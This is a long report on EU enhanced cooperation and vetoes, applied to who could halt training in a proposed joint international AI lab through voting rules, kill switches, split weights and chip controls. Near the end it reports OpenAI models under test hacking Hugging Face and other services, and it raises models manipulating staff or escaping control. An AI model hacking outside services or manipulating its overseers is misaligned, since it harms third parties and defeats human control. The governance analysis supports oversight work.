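Hungary had already agreed to the budget change in December. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, reminded Orbán of this in a letter on 23 February, writing that "when leaders reach a consensus, they are bound by their decision" (Gray, 2026, *EU's Costa urges Hungary's Orban to respect 90 billion euro loan deal*). Costa argued that breaking the agreement would violate sincere cooperation, the treaty principle that requires member states to help one another carry out the Union's tasks. The Commission agreed and added that the deal's only condition, the exemption for the three states, had been met.

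Orbán replied that circumstances had changed. He wrote that he had accepted a decision he personally disliked, that Ukraine had then created an energy emergency in Hungary, and that it was absurd to ask him to act as if nothing had happened.

Costa had the better argument about the promise, since the December agreement did not mention oil. But as Telex points out, the leaders only set guidelines and the ministers in the Council have to adopt the laws, so Hungary could still refuse until they did. Article 327 forbids impeding the cooperation, but judges would probably not have applied it to a vote against a budget change, because the treaty gives every member state that vote. No court appears to have considered either argument before the block ended.

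### How the block ended

The leaders tried again to persuade Orbán at a summit on 19 March and failed. The Commission kept preparing the loan, and on 1 April it sent governments a financing plan for the year, but it still could not pay out any money.

Orbán lost the election on 12 April. The winner, Péter Magyar, said that because no Hungarian money was involved, he did not plan to keep blocking the loan, according to Meduza's *EU approves large loan to Ukraine and 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026). But he too wanted the oil to flow again. On 21 April President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that the repairs were complete, and deliveries resumed the next day. Orbán's government, still in office, lifted the veto, and the Council adopted the budget amendment on 23 April, along with a package of sanctions on Russia that Hungary and Slovakia had also been blocking.

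Hungary got what it had asked for, though it is hard to say how much the veto contributed. OSW treats the resumption of oil flows as the direct reason Hungary gave way. It also thinks the timing, just after the election, was not a coincidence. With Magyar about to take office and committed to importing Russian oil, Ukraine had little reason to keep the pipeline closed and risk losing the loan. On this reading, the veto put pressure on Ukraine, but the change of government made it easier for Ukraine to give in.

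The veto delayed the first instalment, which the Commission had hoped to pay in April. After the veto ended, OSW expected the payment in late May or early June. It estimated that without the loan Ukraine might have been unable to pay its bills as early as June.

### Leaving the loan, keeping a say over the budget

Hungary did not take part in the loan, so it had no vote on how much Ukraine should receive or on what conditions. But it kept its full say over the EU budget that guaranteed the loan. On 23 April the Council also made €45 billion available for 2026, a decision that needed the support of only the 24 participating states and received it from all of them, according to *Council finalises €90 billion support loan to Ukraine* (2026), a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). None of that money could reach Ukraine without the budget guarantee, which required Hungary's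 agreement.

A right to continue without an objecting state therefore helps the group only to the extent that it can still use the shared resources it needs. Sweden could not have stopped the divorce rules in this way, because the participating states applied them in their own courts. Spain could not have stopped the unitary patent this way either, because it is supported by fees from patent owners. A joint AI lab would face the same problem if the members that wanted to continue still needed the objector's consent to use the data centres or the model weights.

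The exemption from the costs also did less than the 24 had hoped. It removed Hungary's financial reason to object, but Hungary kept its vote and could use it over something unrelated to the loan. The 24 would have been safer if the budget amendment had passed before the dispute began, or if they had found a guarantee of their own. In September 2022 member states had backed an earlier, much smaller loan to Ukraine with national guarantees, but guarantees for €90 billion would probably have required long debates in several national parliaments.

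Hungary had less power over another source of money for Ukraine. In 2024 the EU began to spend the profits from frozen Russian assets on arms for Ukraine through the European Peace Facility, a fund outside the EU budget. Hungary had abstained when the Council decided how to allocate the money, and the committee that runs the fund concluded that Hungary therefore had no right to vote on the first payment.

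Hungary challenged that payment in court. In September 2026 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed the case because it had no power to review strategic choices in foreign policy, according to Euractiv's *Avoirs russes gelés* (2026). Magyar was in office by then, and two months later the court closed two similar cases at Hungary's request, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС удовлетворил запрос Венгрии об отзыве жалоб по финансированию ВСУ* (2026). None of these cases concerned the €90 billion loan, which no government appears to have challenged by early December 2026.

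The loan has gone ahead since April. On 30 July the Council approved changes to Ukraine's reform plan so that the country could receive €8.3 billion of the 2026 money, according to European Pravda's *Council of EU revises Ukraine reform plan to unlock €8.3bn in 2026* (2026). But the current long-term budget ends in 2027, and Peters and colleagues note that governments must still settle how to pay the interest from 2028. They will do so in the next long-term budget, which also requires unanimity, so Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia will each have a veto over it. The EU will have to pay its lenders even if one of them blocks the budget.

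## What a veto is worth when the others can go ahead

Hungary was outside the group that lent money to Ukraine but still delayed the loan by two months. In the other four cases, no outside state delayed the group this way. The table compares all five. The time runs from the formal record of deadlock (for the loan, from the failure of the summit plan) to the adoption of the group's rules. Later joiners are states that joined after adoption.

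| Case and main objectors | Deadlock to rules | What they kept | Spill-over onto them | Shared resources they controlled | Later joiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce law: Sweden | 2 years 6 months | Swedish law in Swedish courts | Very little that was new | None | Lithuania, Greece, Estonia |
| Unitary patent: Spain, Italy | 2 years 1 month | No unitary patents on their territory | Exporters face one court for 18 states | None | Italy |
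| Public Prosecutor's Office: Hungary, Poland, Sweden and others | 8 months | National control of prosecutions | Possibly some displaced fraud | None, though they held evidence | Netherlands, Malta, Poland, Sweden, Hungary |
| Financial transaction tax: United Kingdom | No rules adopted | Its own tax system | A tax on some London trades, if the group had agreed | None, though the group wanted help with collection | None; Estonia left |
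| Loan to Ukraine: Hungary, Slovakia, Czechia | 10 weeks | Exemption from the costs | Almost none | The EU budget guarantee | None |

These times exclude the years of earlier talks. Gerards and Wessels (2019), in *Enhancing ‘Enhanced Cooperation’*, found that the first four groups to adopt rules did so 4 to 12 years after the original proposal. The loan went much faster, but its opponents had accepted the arrangement in advance.

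All the objectors kept control at home but lost influence over what the other states did. The value of that influence depended on how well the others could manage without them.

### What the ninth state can demand

Suppose nine states are negotiating a common project. Eight of them will gain 10 each if the ninth joins and 8 each if it stays out. The ninth neither gains nor loses by joining, but the others can pay it to agree.

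If the project needs unanimity, the eight get nothing without the ninth. With it they gain 80 in total, so the ninth can demand up to 80. It would probably settle for less, because it too gets nothing if the talks fail. An even split of the gain, a common assumption in bargaining theory, would give it 40.

If the eight can go ahead alone, they are sure of 64. The ninth state adds only 16, so it can demand at most 16, and an even split of that gain gives it 8. The most it can demand has fallen from 80 to 16, a drop equal to the 64 the others can gain without it.

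A group needs nine members, so the eight would have to find another one. If they could not, the ninth state could again demand up to 80.

Now suppose that the ninth state loses 5 from the project if it stays out and nothing if it joins, perhaps because investment moves to the participating states. It can still ask for 16, but it now loses 5 if the talks fail, so it would pay up to 5 to join. An even split leaves it with 5.5 instead of 8, while the eight together end up with 74.5 instead of 72. The eight get a better bargain because their project would hurt the ninth state if it stayed out, so they have a reason not to reduce that harm.

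If the ninth state bears the cost of 5 whether or not it joins, an even split still gives it a payment of 8, but it has only 3 left after the cost. With a veto, it could have refused to agree until the others at least covered its loss.

The loan to Ukraine was different because the group needed something Hungary controlled. In the example, the eight would be unable to collect their 64 unless the ninth state consented to the use of a common fund. The ninth could then again demand up to 80, even though it had no vote on the project itself.

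A participating state can hold out in the same way. If the eight must agree unanimously and cannot replace a member that refuses, any one of them can block the other seven's gains of 56. Austria was in roughly this position over the transaction tax.

Governments seldom pay each other for votes. Bordignon and Brusco (2003), in *On Enhanced Cooperation*, note that the EU usually compensates a country by altering other legislation or by giving it grants meant for other purposes. The objector would therefore often receive its 16 or 80 as a concession in the text, such as the clause Malta obtained on divorce. The example also assumes that the eight would rather go ahead than wait. If the project were worth little without the ninth state, the others could not credibly threaten to go ahead without it.

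### Why some outsiders join later

A state that stays out at first may change its mind once it sees the group at work. Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union*, argues that this depends mainly on the kind of good the group produces. Outsiders are most likely to join if the group can keep the benefits from them and those benefits grow with each new member. For example, travellers from a state outside a border-free area still queue at its borders, and the area becomes more useful as more states join.

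Outsiders are least likely to join when the policy concerns a common-pool resource, which everyone can use but which each user leaves smaller for the rest. Taxation of mobile capital is an example. If a group of states raises these taxes, some capital moves elsewhere, and the outsiders gain by staying out. Kölliker places four other types of good between these two extremes.

Kölliker compared the theory with four European policies. The euro, the Schengen area and the Dublin Convention, which determines which state handles an asylum claim, all had benefits of the first kind and attracted reluctant states. Tax harmonisation was a common-pool problem and made little progress. These results fit the theory, but four policies are a small sample, and none of them used enhanced cooperation, which no group of states had yet tried.

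The later cases fit Kölliker's argument less neatly. As he would expect, no outsider joined the transaction tax group, but the group never adopted a tax. The loan fits better, because if it helps Ukraine defend itself, Hungary and Slovakia are safer too, whether or not they pay.

The patent looks like a good that becomes more valuable as more states take part, but the participating states cannot deny it to Spanish firms. Joining would mainly extend the patent to Spain's own territory, which its government does not want under the present language rules. Kölliker's theory can accommodate this, but only after a close look at who receives which benefit. That creates some risk of classifying the patent to fit an outcome already known.

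The prosecutor's office is the hardest case for the theory to explain. Gerards and Wessels saw a clear danger that outsiders would free-ride on it, because money it recovers for the EU budget benefits every member state. Yet it has attracted more late joiners than any other group. Philippart, a Commission official who favours wider use of the procedure, suggests in *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’* that one reason is the risk of fraud moving to states outside the office.

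Domestic politics probably explains more. *To join or not to join* (Ugarte Díez, 2022) compared the states inside and outside the office when it had 22 members, looking for combinations of conditions that distinguished the two groups. States with close economic and political ties to other members, or with greater relative power, tended to join if neither their governing parties nor their public were Eurosceptic. States with Eurosceptic governing parties, or with better standards of governance than elsewhere in the EU, tended to stay out.

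Poland and Hungary joined soon after Eurosceptic governments lost power, which supports this explanation. Sweden's joining in 2024 supports it less, since it came without any obvious decline in the country's standards of governance.

#### The advantage of writing the rules first

Bordignon and Brusco ask what an outsider loses if it joins after the others have set the rules. Their model has three countries and two periods. Each country's accounting standard is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the cost of changing it rises with the square of the distance moved. Two countries start close together, say at 0 and 0.4, and the third starts at 1. A common standard would make investment abroad easier, but in the first period nobody knows whether the gains will be large enough to matter.

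If they are, all three countries will want a common standard in the second period. The standard with the lowest total cost is the average of their starting points, about 0.47. If they can commit to that figure in advance, the two neighbours can harmonise early without any loss to the third country.

Without a binding commitment, the two neighbours have a reason to stay closer to their starting points, because the later compromise will depend on each country's position at that time. The third country does the same, but the pair counts twice in the average. With an even chance of large gains, and countries that adapt fully to a new standard, the compromise in the model is about 0.44. The third country therefore has to move further than it would with a binding commitment.

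That loss is small, but the actual EU rules are harsher than this version of the model, because a late joiner has to accept the group's rules as they stand. The two neighbours would choose a standard near 0.2 on their own. Bordignon and Brusco conclude that the third country may prefer to join at once, even on terms it dislikes, so that it has a say. On this view, a group's right to go ahead leads to more rules shared by every country, as well as more small groups.

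Italy's behaviour partly supports this. It joined the prosecutor's office in time to vote on the regulation, but joined the patent group only after the others had settled the language rules. The model is not useful for Sweden's case, because Sweden did not expect to want the divorce rules later and so lost little by letting others write them.

#### When groups form at all

Kroll and Leuffen (2015), in *Enhanced Cooperation in Practice*, studied an earlier step, the decision to use the procedure. They started from the idea that governments weigh the voting rules, each other's preferences and the policy's externalities, meaning its effects on states that do not take part. They compared nine cases, traced how events unfolded within cases, and found that the use of enhanced cooperation depends largely on those externalities.

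Divorce law and couples' property fit well, since Gerards and Wessels, drawing on that study, describe both as having neutral externalities or none. The participating states did not have to worry that outsiders would profit at their expense. A 2005 proposal for common car taxes also fits. A member of the European Parliament suggested enhanced cooperation, but governments dropped the proposal. Böttner (2022), in *The Instrument of Enhanced Cooperation*, thinks it likely that the willing states did not want to take on a burden that the others would avoid.

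The prosecutor's office and the loan came after Kroll and Leuffen's study, and both went ahead although outsiders could benefit without contributing. With the loan, the participants evidently cared more about getting money to Ukraine in time than about three free riders whose share of the cost would have been small. Free riding would matter more if the outsiders were larger.

Harstad's theoretical paper *Flexible Integration* likewise finds that voluntary participation works better when members differ widely and the externality is small. In *From Club to Commons*, Anghel and Jones (2025) argue that the EU increasingly manages resources it cannot easily refuse to outsiders. If they are right, future groups may find it harder to attract reluctant states with benefits.

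### Whether the threat alone produces agreement

Supporters of enhanced cooperation often argue that it can work without anyone using it, because a reluctant government accepts a compromise for the whole Union when it sees that the others may go ahead without it. Philippart calls this the "shadow of enhanced cooperation".

*Club-in-the-club* (Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues, 2012) gives the best formal account. In its model, the members of an organisation produce something together, and the amount depends on whoever contributes least. Under unanimity, the member with the highest costs therefore sets the level for everyone. The other members can threaten to form an inner club, which would do more but also make the organisation less valuable to all its members, including those left outside.

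Suppose the most reluctant of ten members would choose an effort level of 2, which gives it a net benefit of 10. If an inner club of the other nine would reduce this benefit to 9.1, the reluctant member will accept any common effort level up to 2.6, where its net benefit is also 9.1. It gives up some of the benefit its veto protected to keep the others from forming the club.

The threat to go ahead without a reluctant member works only if that member cannot veto the inner club and would be harmed by it. A member that loses nothing by being left out has no reason to give way. Even if both conditions hold, the model has another possible outcome in which nobody expects the others to form a club, so nobody starts one and the veto remains effective.

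The second condition conflicts with the treaty's safeguards for non-participating states, because the better those safeguards work, the less a government has to fear from being left out. This helps explain why the prospect of a smaller group did not change Sweden's position on divorce. The United Kingdom did not give way either, although the transaction tax threatened it with much greater harm.

#### Two agreements and their limits

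Böttner identifies two proposals that all the member states accepted after there was talk of going ahead without the holdouts. The better known is the European Arrest Warrant, which replaced slow extradition procedures. The Commission proposed it on 19 September 2001. For a list of offences, a state would have to hand over a suspect without checking that the act was also a crime under its own law. Italy wanted a shorter list. The Commission and Parliament both favoured going ahead without Italy if necessary. Italy gave in, and the Council adopted the measure in June 2002.

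Böttner attributes Italy's change of position to outside pressure and damage to the government's reputation at home. The attacks of 11 September, eight days before the proposal, had also made delay harder to defend. The Treaty of Amsterdam was still in force, so Italy could have vetoed the formation of a group. The threat did not meet the first of Berglöf and colleagues' conditions, and political embarrassment probably did more to change Italy's position than the legal procedure did.

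The other file was a directive on energy taxes, proposed in 1997. The Commission publicly considered enhanced cooperation in 2001, after four years without agreement. EU leaders discussed the taxes in March 2002, and ministers adopted the directive in October 2003. By then the Treaty of Nice had removed the veto over new groups, which may have helped. But bargaining continued for two years after the Commission's suggestion, so the link between the suggestion and the directive's adoption is weak.

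Böttner also describes three proposals for which enhanced cooperation was suggested but not used. The first concerned the car taxes, and the second, from 2008, concerned equal treatment outside the workplace. Italy suggested enhanced cooperation for the second in late 2014, while chairing the Council, but ministers rejected it, partly because they wanted basic rights to be protected consistently across the Union. The third, a 2012 proposal for a European legal form for charitable foundations, also failed. Some members of Parliament wanted a smaller group to adopt it, but lawyers were unsure whether a group could use the treaty article it was based on.

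Willing governments could also go ahead without the others in the disputes over divorce, the patent, couples' property, the transaction tax and the prosecutor's office, but that option did not bring all member states to agreement in any of them. That makes two agreements in ten files, and both have other plausible causes. The count may be too low, because it would miss a government that quietly gave way before anyone mentioned a smaller group.

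Governments have rarely used enhanced cooperation. It seems more likely that for many years the procedure was too slow and uncertain to work as a threat than that the threat alone made opponents give way. If the threat had worked, fewer proposals should have stayed blocked. Gerards and Wessels point out that after the financial crisis governments repeatedly made agreements outside the EU treaties instead, such as the Fiscal Compact on national budgets.

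That could be changing. According to Philippart, the presidents of the Commission and the European Council spoke in February 2026 of using enhanced cooperation for two economic projects if agreement on them fails by the end of the year. The projects are an optional European company form, known as EU Inc., and the first phase of a plan to integrate capital markets. A company form that attracts investors to the participating states would put pressure on the states that stay out, so these projects are a better test of the threat to go ahead without them than divorce was.

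### Obstruction or protection

Defenders of enhanced cooperation say it corrects a defect of unanimity. Böttner argues that without it, governments could only abandon a project or keep negotiating until everyone agreed, and that an ambitious measure adopted by some members serves the Union at least as well as a weak compromise adopted by all. Berglöf and colleagues argue that when common action needs everyone's consent, a single member can impose its preferred level of effort on all the rest.

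Defenders can add that the objecting state keeps its own rules. Ugarte Díez's literature review cites Bellamy and Kröger, who argue that such differences between states' rules can make the EU more legitimate because they respect the variety of its peoples.

Critics reply that a veto was supposed to do more than let a state stay out. Böttner, who does not share the criticism, cites Lamping's view that the patent group undermined the protection that unanimity gave and unlawfully bypassed the treaty's decision-making rules. The Court of Justice rejected the legal argument. The complaint can still be fair politically, since a government that gave up other demands in treaty talks to secure a veto may have received less than it expected.

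An obvious weakness in the complaint is that Spain and Italy ratified the Treaty of Lisbon, which contained both the unanimity rule on patent languages and the procedure that allowed others to go ahead. They had accepted a veto with a known exception. But when they ratified, no group of states had ever used that exception, so they had little reason to think it would matter within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

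The strength of each view also depends on how much the group's rules affect outsiders. When they have almost no effect outside the group, as with divorce, a veto would mainly let one state decide how others govern themselves. When outsiders bear a real cost, as they would have under the first transaction tax proposal, the veto was their way to obtain compensation. Bordignon and Brusco argue that a group should then commit to terms that take account of the outsiders, compensate them, or give them some part in its decisions. The treaties offer only some of this. Ministers from outside states have no vote, and although members of the European Parliament from those states do, Parliament gives only an opinion on tax and family law.

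Another argument for the procedure is that governments take turns at being outvoted, so a government that loses from it on one subject may gain from it on another. Sweden stayed out of the divorce rules but joined the patent group. Hungary joined the divorce group but stayed out of the one on couples' property.

Gerards and Wessels found that, in the groups formed by 2019, northern, central and eastern states took part less often than western and southern ones, while France and Germany took part every time. Both have also joined the loan to Ukraine. Neither country has yet tried to prevent something that a group then did without it through the EU's institutions.

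## Who could stop training in a proposed joint AI lab

No government has yet used a right to halt a joint AI lab, because no such lab has started work. The closest project is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which seven European countries launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. In *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency presents it as a public-private initiative for European research. The lab will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the project combines public computing time with private commitments of €800 million over five years.

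Governments also took two steps towards international oversight of AI in 2026, but neither created a lab. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China describes it as a body for cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

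Detailed rules for halting a joint lab exist mainly in researchers' proposals, which no government has adopted. The proposals differ on who can stop a training run, who can restart it, and whether the other members may continue without the member that objected.

### Votes on a deployment

The research organisation Forethought published one of the most detailed designs, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, in January 2026 as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they are concrete enough to show who would hold power.

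The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The members would pay one or more AI companies to develop the models.

Votes would follow equity, the share of the project that each member owns. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, mainly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Non-founding members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy equity too, but only countries would vote.

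Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model is a major decision, for which Forethought gives two different rules. The summary of the design requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The table shows who could block a deployment under each rule. It assumes that countries buy all the equity on offer and that every share carries a vote.

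| States voting against | Their votes | Summary: two-thirds of votes and six founders | Draft treaty: two-thirds of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Blocked | Blocked |
| Any three other founders | Under 15% | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Any four other founders | Under 15% | Blocked | Not blocked |
| All eight other founders | 15% | Blocked | Not blocked |
| All eight, plus non-founding countries with 19% | 34% | Blocked | Blocked |

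The requirement for six founders lets America's allies block a decision regardless of how much they have invested. Without that requirement, all eight together would still need just over 18% more from countries outside the founding group.

A founder that negotiated a right to stop training could also lose it in a later vote, because amending the draft treaty is itself a major decision. The United States and non-founding countries with 15% could amend the treaty even if all eight other founders objected.

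Even the 52% is less certain than it looks, because companies might own some of the equity without voting, and some might remain unsold. Suppose only the nine founders, who hold 67% of the equity, have votes at the start. If a major decision such as a deployment needs two-thirds of all equity (66.7%), any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block it. The eight smaller founders hold almost two points each on average, so nearly all of them would probably have a veto.

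But if a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes that members can cast, the United States has 52 of 67, or about 78%, and could approve a deployment alone under the draft treaty. It would keep this power until the other voting countries together held more than 26%, half the American share. The draft treaty does not settle which count applies.

### Intelsat's 60-day rule

Forethought based much of its design on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The founding agreement took effect on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated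 from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also had to persuade some of the Europeans.

For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States then needed only 8.5% from others, which Canada, Australia and Japan could together supply exactly.

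The European founders had about 31.4% of the votes. During the first 60 days, opponents needed more than 27.4% to block a decision that the United States supported, so a united Europe could do it alone. After that they needed more than 31.4%, so Europe also had to win over Canada, Australia or Japan. The United States could block these decisions at any time, because they always required its votes.

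In practice, Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They accepted the interim rules partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%.

A similar clause in a joint AI lab could reduce a minority's veto over training to a two-month delay, much as Article 86 limits a veto over a European prosecutor to four months. The objectors would have time to present evidence and look for allies, but the delay would not help them if the danger remained after 60 days and nobody else had changed their mind. Forethought's 2026 design has no such clause, so objectors with enough votes or enough founders on their side could block a deployment indefinitely.

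### Stopping a run that has already started

A model could become dangerous during training, before the vote on deployment. Forethought's draft treaty does not list pausing a training run among the major decisions. If a pause counts as an ordinary decision, the United States could order one on its own, refuse one that all the other members wanted, or end one whenever it chose.

The draft treaty introduces its list of major decisions with the word "include", so the list may not be complete, and a pause might also count as a major decision. But treating it as one would not help a cautious minority, which would then need two-thirds of the votes to stop a training run. The minority would be better protected if the lab needed two-thirds of the votes to continue. The treaty requires a responsible scaling policy, which links further development to safety measures and needs two-thirds of the votes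 to pass. That policy could require a two-thirds vote to continue at certain points, but the treaty does not guarantee this.

Checkpoints of this kind are central to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which plans for a project run by the US government alone, so no other government has a veto. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could have a training run stopped immediately by asking a designated contact. Senior staff could take turns in this role. The person on duty would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

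Keeping the training run paused would require approval from increasingly senior people. Staff might have to justify the pause to the compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the case would reach the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The president could also order a halt.

The board, made up of technical experts, would decide whether training could resume. The technical teams would first have to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that resuming would not create an intolerable risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority of the board to restart training, but only a simple majority for decisions that are easier to reverse.

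The same rule could protect a minority of governments in a joint lab. Suppose the board had one member from each of nine countries and needed six votes to resume training. Any four countries could then keep the run stopped. If the board instead needed six votes to extend a pause, any four could make training restart.

Letting every employee stop training creates a risk of sabotage, so Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. The risk would probably be greater in a joint lab, because a government could press its own citizens there to stop a run for reasons unrelated to safety. Hungary's use of its veto over the loan to Ukraine in a dispute about oil is a reason to take this risk seriously. Requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage.

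A government might also use a veto to keep a dangerous training run going. This could happen under the treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop countries from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until they can do so safely, and do not propose a joint lab.

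The treaty would limit training by the number of calculations it uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would generally prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could prevent such a run from starting.

A technical body could monitor the training run, order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities or behaviour, and later decide when training might resume. But an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee this body, and either member could veto its decisions. The draft makes no exception for orders to pause, so either government could apparently cancel a pause that the other considered necessary. Either could also veto a decision to resume. The treaty's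 other parties would have no vote on the matter.

The Council could also let emergency restrictions lapse. The head of the technical body could lower the training limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. After thirty days, the lower limits would need the Council's approval to stay in force, and a single member could block it. As with Intelsat's 60-day rule, a government that wanted to go ahead would only have to wait out the thirty days.

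### Kill switches and split model weights

A government that lost a vote could still stop training if it controlled equipment that the others needed. Forethought would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and spread the rest across the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in every centre. This is meant to prevent the United States from seizing the data centres once the project has built AGI.

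On the most natural reading of the design, New Zealand's leader could shut down a training run that the other eight founders wanted to finish. That would give New Zealand much more power to halt training than its vote does. But the design does not specify whether one leader could act alone or whether a switch would work on data centres in other countries. It also has no rule for turning the data centres back on.

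The switches may also conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends keeping data centres disconnected from outside networks, which rules out a remote shutdown device. Even the US president would have to send a shutdown order to the designated contact inside the project. If a joint lab followed this advice, other leaders would depend on someone at an American site to carry out their order. The switch would therefore be least reliable during an American takeover, the situation Forethought designed it for.

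The founders would also split the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. Any four founders could therefore keep a stored model locked, even if they lacked the votes to block its deployment under the draft treaty. The United States would count as only one founder here, so six of the others could unlock the model without it.

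Splitting the weights would probably be less useful for stopping a training run in progress than for controlling whether anyone can use the finished model or start training it further. Computers normally need to read the weights to train a model, so during a run the founders would already have agreed to decrypt them, or the lab would not yet have split them.

The main design includes a kill switch and a share of the weights for the founders, but the draft treaty includes neither. If governments adopted that text as written, the founders would have no treaty right to either.

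### Chips that need permission to continue

Governments could also build the need for consent into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an attached processor that enforces agreed rules on their use. Several major states or groups of states would all have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after a fixed period, such as three months, and the chip would lock if its owner had not installed a new version by then.

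In the simplest form of this system, one approver could stop every chip by refusing to sign the next version of the rules. It could not do so in an emergency, because if the approvers had renewed the rules a week earlier, its refusal would not take effect for almost three months.

Because every approver would have to sign, the one most willing to accept risk could block tighter rules. Once the existing rules expired, though, the most cautious approver could stop everyone from training by refusing to sign.

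Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could use this power to extract excessive concessions. A state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could even refuse to sign so that everyone else's chips would shut down. They suggest letting some of the approvers, perhaps a majority, extend the existing rules when the full group cannot agree on new ones. A single approver could then still block a change to the rules, but could not stop training that the existing rules permitted.

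An approver's power to halt training would depend on how many signatures an extension needed. If one were enough, no approver could stop another from continuing. If two of three approvers had to sign, a single objector could not stop training, but two together could threaten to shut down the third.

Aarne and Petrie also consider having chips return to restrictive baseline rules, instead of locking, when their current rules expire. The baseline rules would always allow small computations and might allow most uses other than AI research and development. A disagreement among the approvers could then stop frontier training without shutting down services that already depended on AI.

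This would make a veto less destructive, and so easier for governments to accept. Aarne and Petrie even set out a case for keeping the veto, since advanced AI could affect humanity's survival and all the major powers arguably should consent to its development. But they expect major states would refuse to give up frontier research indefinitely. The baseline rules would also be very hard to build into early versions of the technology.

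### Whether the others may continue

Under Forethought's proposal, the project's founding members would promise to train frontier models only through the joint project. Under the draft treaty, a member that wanted to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP on a model of its own would need the project's approval. The member would also have to accept oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

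Approval for such a run is not on the list of major decisions. If a simple majority is enough, the United States could use its 52% to approve its own training, while the other eight founders could not approve theirs without American support. If Germany used a kill switch to stop the joint project, the United States might therefore be able to continue lawfully in a separate American data centre, within the limit on automated research. The other founders would not have this option if the United States stopped the project.

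The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so a founder that objected to the project would have no agreed way to leave with its money or chips. The treaty is meant to be temporary, however, and permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Scher and colleagues would let a country withdraw, but leaving would not free it to train the models it wanted. It would have to give twelve months' notice, but need only show that, in its own judgement, extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During the notice period, it would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining parties could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes.

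## When one member halts and the others continue

Suppose nine governments run a joint AI lab, and a training run has six months left. After seeing tests on the unfinished model, one founding government concludes that the run is dangerous and uses its right to halt it. The other eight have seen the same tests, but they think that government is mistaken and want to finish the run without it.

The proposals for a joint lab do not work out how a dispute would end if one member halted and the others continued, so the scenario here is a thought experiment. Its figures are assumptions, and the inferences from them are this report's own, except where a source is cited.

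AI companies have already halted training because of safety concerns. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller ones. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after incidents of its own.

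Each company was stopping its own work, and nobody else had the model and the computers to finish the run, but competitors could continue their own work. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that summer acknowledging that no company could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a joint lab, the halting founder would also face competition from its own partners.

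### The halting member still bears the risk

The divorce rules that other states adopted without Sweden had little effect on people there. A founder that leaves the lab can keep its money and staff out of the training run, but its people could still be harmed if the finished model escapes human control or helps someone release a pathogen. Leaving may even make the founder worse off, because it would face the same risk without a vote, inside information or a share of the benefits.

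In the earlier bargaining example, a state with a veto could hold out until the others covered its loss. But no payment could cover a catastrophe, so the founder would need changes to the run.

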